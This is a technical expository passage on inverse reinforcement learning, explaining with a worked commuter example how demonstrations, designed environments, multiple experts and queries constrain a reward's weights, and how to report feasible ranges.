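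The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate weight vectors and acts on the one at its centre. Each demonstration rules out half the ellipsoid, and the learner then draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With d weights, it makes at most

2d(d+1) · log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, whatever tasks it faces. For two weights and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 76.

This guarantee, like the one for matching feature expectations, covers performance and not the weights. If B never closes and no better route opens, a learner that takes B makes no mistakes and receives no further demonstrations. Its weights are certain to be within ε of the true weights only once no possible task could lead it to make another mistake.

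The weights are easier to find if the learner can choose the added rewards. Amin and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations then grows only with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Imagine that an employer pays the commuter for each unit of time saved, in the same units as the commuter's own reward. The commuter switches from B to A once the payment reaches 1.17. A payment for each unit of comfort instead makes the commuter switch to C at 0.17. Each threshold gives an equation:

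- B ties with A: 0.7w₂ = 0.3(w₁ + 1.17)
- B ties with C: 0.7w₁ = 0.3(w₂ + 0.17)

The only solution, apart from rounding, is (0.35, 0.65). The scale is now known too, because a commuter with weights twice as large would demand twice the payment. The method assumes that the payment simply adds to the commuter's own reward, but real people may not treat it that way.

If the environment is fixed, added rewards still can't reveal the weight along a combination of features whose total is the same under every policy, such as the sum of the lane indicators. Along other combinations, the precision of the estimate depends on how widely the available policies differ in their totals.

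### Testing where an error would cost most

A learner can also choose environments by how much loss its uncertainty about the reward would cause. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a probability distribution over rewards. For each candidate environment, they calculate the lowest average loss that any policy could achieve over this distribution, and they ask the expert for a demonstration in the environment where that loss is highest.

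Suppose the analyst considers every w₁ from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely. With the original five routes, the loss is zero because B is best throughout the range. With B closed and F and G open, the learner's lowest possible average loss is 0.05. With B closed and no new routes, it is 0.1, so the analyst should observe the commuter's choice in that case. The choice between A and C would split the range at 0.5, as the choice between F and G would, but a wrong guess between A and C leads to a larger loss.

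In one of their mazes, the expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Repeated demonstrations in that maze would show only the nearest goal, but demonstrations in three mazes chosen by their method were enough to locate all three goals and most of the lava.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the highest loss reaches zero, the average reward leads to optimal behaviour in every candidate environment. It may not do so in other environments or resemble the expert's reward. If the only candidates were the original five routes and the same five with D closed, the loss would be zero from the start. The learner would have no reason to ask for another demonstration, even though it still couldn't tell which feature the commuter cares about more.

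### Two environments and a known kind of noise

These methods need many environments because a perfect expert's choices show only which option is better. If the expert chooses with a known kind of randomness, the choices also show how much better it is, and two environments can then be enough.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study experts who maximise reward plus a bonus of known strength λ for randomness. They prove that the rewards that fit such an expert's policy π are exactly those of the form

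r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of the state. The function v is the value the expert expects from each state onwards. The policy shows how strongly the expert prefers one action to another, but not how much of that preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from where the action leads.

Suppose a second expert has the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. The reward must have the same form for both experts, with each expert's own π and v. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, so 100 states and four actions give 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition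 in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail when different shaping terms in the two environments turn the true reward into the same wrong one.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into one a computer can check. With |S| states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1. In a grid with 100 states, either two levels of random movement or two discount factors were enough to reach this rank.

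However, no number of experts is enough to determine the weight on a feature that their actions can't affect, such as the weather. A commuter may love sunny days, but the choice of route doesn't reveal this preference because it doesn't change the weather.

Known features can solve this problem. Rolland and colleagues describe a firm that decides how much to invest while outside factors change its productivity. The model has 400 states, so the equations would need rank 799, but their rank is only 552. The firm's true reward is a weighted sum of its output, remaining capital and new investment, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. When the reward is restricted to weighted sums of these three features, the equations have full rank, and the researchers recovered the weights exactly. This is the strongest case so far for reading weights as trade-offs, and it holds if the firm cares only about these features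 and chooses with the assumed randomness.

The experts must also have the same weights. Suppose the commuter takes G and a neighbour with weights of (0.65, 0.35) takes F. An analyst who assumes that both have the same weights would infer that w₁ is at most 0.5 from G and at least 0.5 from F, and conclude that it is exactly 0.5, which is wrong for both.

Small errors in estimating the transition probabilities can also make a matrix look as if it has full rank when it doesn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close it is to losing another rank, to exceed a threshold. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5 times the largest error in the transition matrices. Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors in the data become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

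Predicting behaviour in a new environment takes less evidence than finding the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts are enough for this prediction whenever observing a third expert in the new environment would not narrow the reward further. In a grid with random wind, the reward stayed ambiguous no matter how many experts they observed, but after four experts, every reward that still fitted the observations led to the best policy under any new pattern of wind. For the commuter, the range 0.3–0.5 is enough to predict a choice between F and G, but not between G and B.

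### Asking the expert

Answers to questions can narrow the weights without any environments. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, ask a person to compare two invented outcomes, which need not be possible in any real environment. Each answer removes part of the feasible cone, and they choose the next question to cut through the centre of what is left. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and only logarithmically with the desired precision.

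Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, since every question leaves some weights feasible whichever way the person answers. But it also means that a wrong answer goes unnoticed. If the commuter carelessly says that F is better than G, the range becomes 0.5–0.7. All later questions concern weights inside that range, so the analyst ends up at 0.5 instead of 0.35 even if the commuter answers them all correctly. Repeating an early question from time to time would catch such errors.

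### What one environment supports

Often nobody can change the environment or question the expert. The analyst can still report how far each trade-off could vary, which takes two linear programs per ratio. To find the range of w₁/w₂, fix w₂ at 1, then find the smallest and largest w₁ for which the expert is optimal. For the commuter these are 0.43 and 2.33. (This assumes that w₂ is positive. If it could be zero, the ratio may have no upper limit.)

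In a longer task, one constraint per policy would be far too many. Kim and colleagues use a shorter list, which adds an unknown number v(s) for each state. In the notation used here, the conditions are:

- v(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a;
- the average of v over the starting states is at most w·μ_E.

In every state, any v that satisfies the first condition is at least as high as the best achievable value. The second condition then ensures that no policy beats the expert. With ten states and five actions, this gives 51 constraints instead of almost ten million.

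The constraints have to be looser if the data or the expert is imperfect. Suppose the analyst averages the scores of 220 trips and gets (0.66, 0.68) instead of (0.7, 0.7). If the analyst treats these averages as exact, no non-zero weights explain the commuter's behavior, because route B was available and better. By Hoeffding's inequality, both averages are within 0.1 of the true values with a probability of about 95 percent. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the commuter's estimated value is then also off by at most 0.1, so the analyst can add 0.1 to the commuter's side of every inequality. The analyst can add a further allowance for the commuter's own mistakes in the same way.

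| Commuter's scores | Allowance for sampling | Allowance for mistakes | Range of w₁ | Comfort given up per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7), exact | 0 | 0 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.43–2.33 |
| (0.7, 0.7), exact | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.33–3.00 |
| (0.66, 0.68), estimated | 0.1 | 0 | 0.22–0.76 | 0.29–3.25 |
| (0.66, 0.68), estimated | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17–0.81 | 0.21–4.37 |

More trips reduce the allowance for sampling, but the data don't determine the allowance for mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning an unknown allowance, starting with a generous value and lowering it while checking how well the result performs. That makes sense for training a policy, but it is risky for reporting a trade-off, because good performance doesn't show that the true weights are still in the range. It seems safer to publish the range for several allowances, as in the table.

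Several imperfect experts can make up for gaps in one another's knowledge. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the policy that was optimal under the true reward fell 0.389 short of the best policy under the reward their method recovered. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043, although none of them was any better than the first. For a maximum entropy method given the same demonstrations, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. These figures measure how well the recovered rewards explain optimal behaviour, so they don't show that the rewards themselves were accurate.

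Rerunning the algorithm from many starting policies is an easier check, but it underestimates the ambiguity. For the commuter, runs of the projection method give values of w₁ from 0.33 to 0.67, which is narrower than the feasible range. If D's time score rose to 0.8, the spread would shrink to 0.33–0.56 while the feasible range stayed the same. Disagreement between runs therefore proves that the weights are not unique, but the weights may not be unique even if all the runs agree.

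### Conclusions that hold for all the weights

Some conclusions hold for all feasible weights. An analyst can test whether the commuter would prefer one route to another by minimizing the first route's value minus the second's over those weights, which is again a linear program. If the minimum is positive, the preference for the first route is certain, given the features and the assumption that the commuter chooses optimally.

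Compared with B, a new route that scores (0.75, 0.68) gives up 0.02 of comfort to save 0.05 of time, or 0.4 units of comfort per unit of time. Every feasible commuter would give up at least 0.43, so all would switch. A route that scores (0.75, 0.58) gives up 2.4 units of comfort per unit of time, more than the maximum of 2.33 that any feasible commuter would accept, so none would switch. The evidence doesn't determine the choice at rates between 0.43 and 2.33, or whether time matters more than comfort. With the range in the last row of the table, neither prediction would be certain.

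An analyst who has to act without knowing the weights can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. With B closed and F and G open, always taking F could lose as much as 0.2 per trip, if w₁ is 0.3, and always taking G could lose as much if w₁ is 0.7. Tossing a coin between them limits the expected loss to 0.1. If B were open as well, taking B would limit it to 0.05, even though F or G might well be better.

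*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* objects that this approach can be too cautious, is generally hard to compute in large problems, and works only if the analyst limits the size of the reward, since otherwise the worst-case loss is infinite. The choice of limit may bias the result. In the commuter's case, the limit is that the weights must add up to 1.

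### Can one reward represent the whole set?

The same work recommends minimising the average loss instead. A policy's loss is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value. The best achievable value doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks, so the learner only has to maximise the policy's average value. Because value is linear in the reward, a policy's average value equals its value under the average reward. The learner can therefore choose a policy using a single reward, the centroid of the feasible set.

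The centre depends on how the analyst weights the candidates, and weighting them all equally favours some routes over others. If every direction of w is equally likely, C has a 31 percent probability of being the commuter's best route and B has only 12 percent, because the cone at C is much wider. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* corrects this with a distribution under which every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal. If the expert acts optimally, the centre is then a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visits.

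For the commuter, taking B would earn 1 and any other route 0. This reward reproduces the commuter's behaviour, but no weights on time and comfort can express it. If B closed, A would be worth no more than D under this reward, even though D is just as uncomfortable and saves half as much time. For an expert who chooses with the randomness Cao and colleagues assume, the centre is Rawat and Rust's empty reward, the logarithm of the probability of each action. In simulations, policies based on these centres still chose the expert's actions in a grid where the arrows moved the agent in the opposite direction. That may be the best available guess, but it isn't evidence of what the expert wanted. The distribution behind it is explicitly a mathematical tool, not a belief about the expert.

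The analytic centre, which Shi and Knox use to choose questions, would be an equally poor estimate of the commuter's weights. It is the point that maximises the product of the distances to all the constraints. With the constraints from A and C, it lies at w₁ = 0.5. If a map lists A as two routes with identical scores, the constraint from A counts twice and the centre moves to 0.43, although the feasible weights are unchanged.

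Kim and colleagues instead take a baseline policy known to be poor and choose as their representative the feasible reward under which the demonstrators beat it by the widest margin. With D as the baseline, the commuter's margin is 0.2w₁ + 0.7w₂, which is largest at (0.3, 0.7). With E, the margin is largest at (0.7, 0.3). Two analysts who followed this rule could therefore report opposite priorities for the same commuter, only because they chose different bad routes for comparison.
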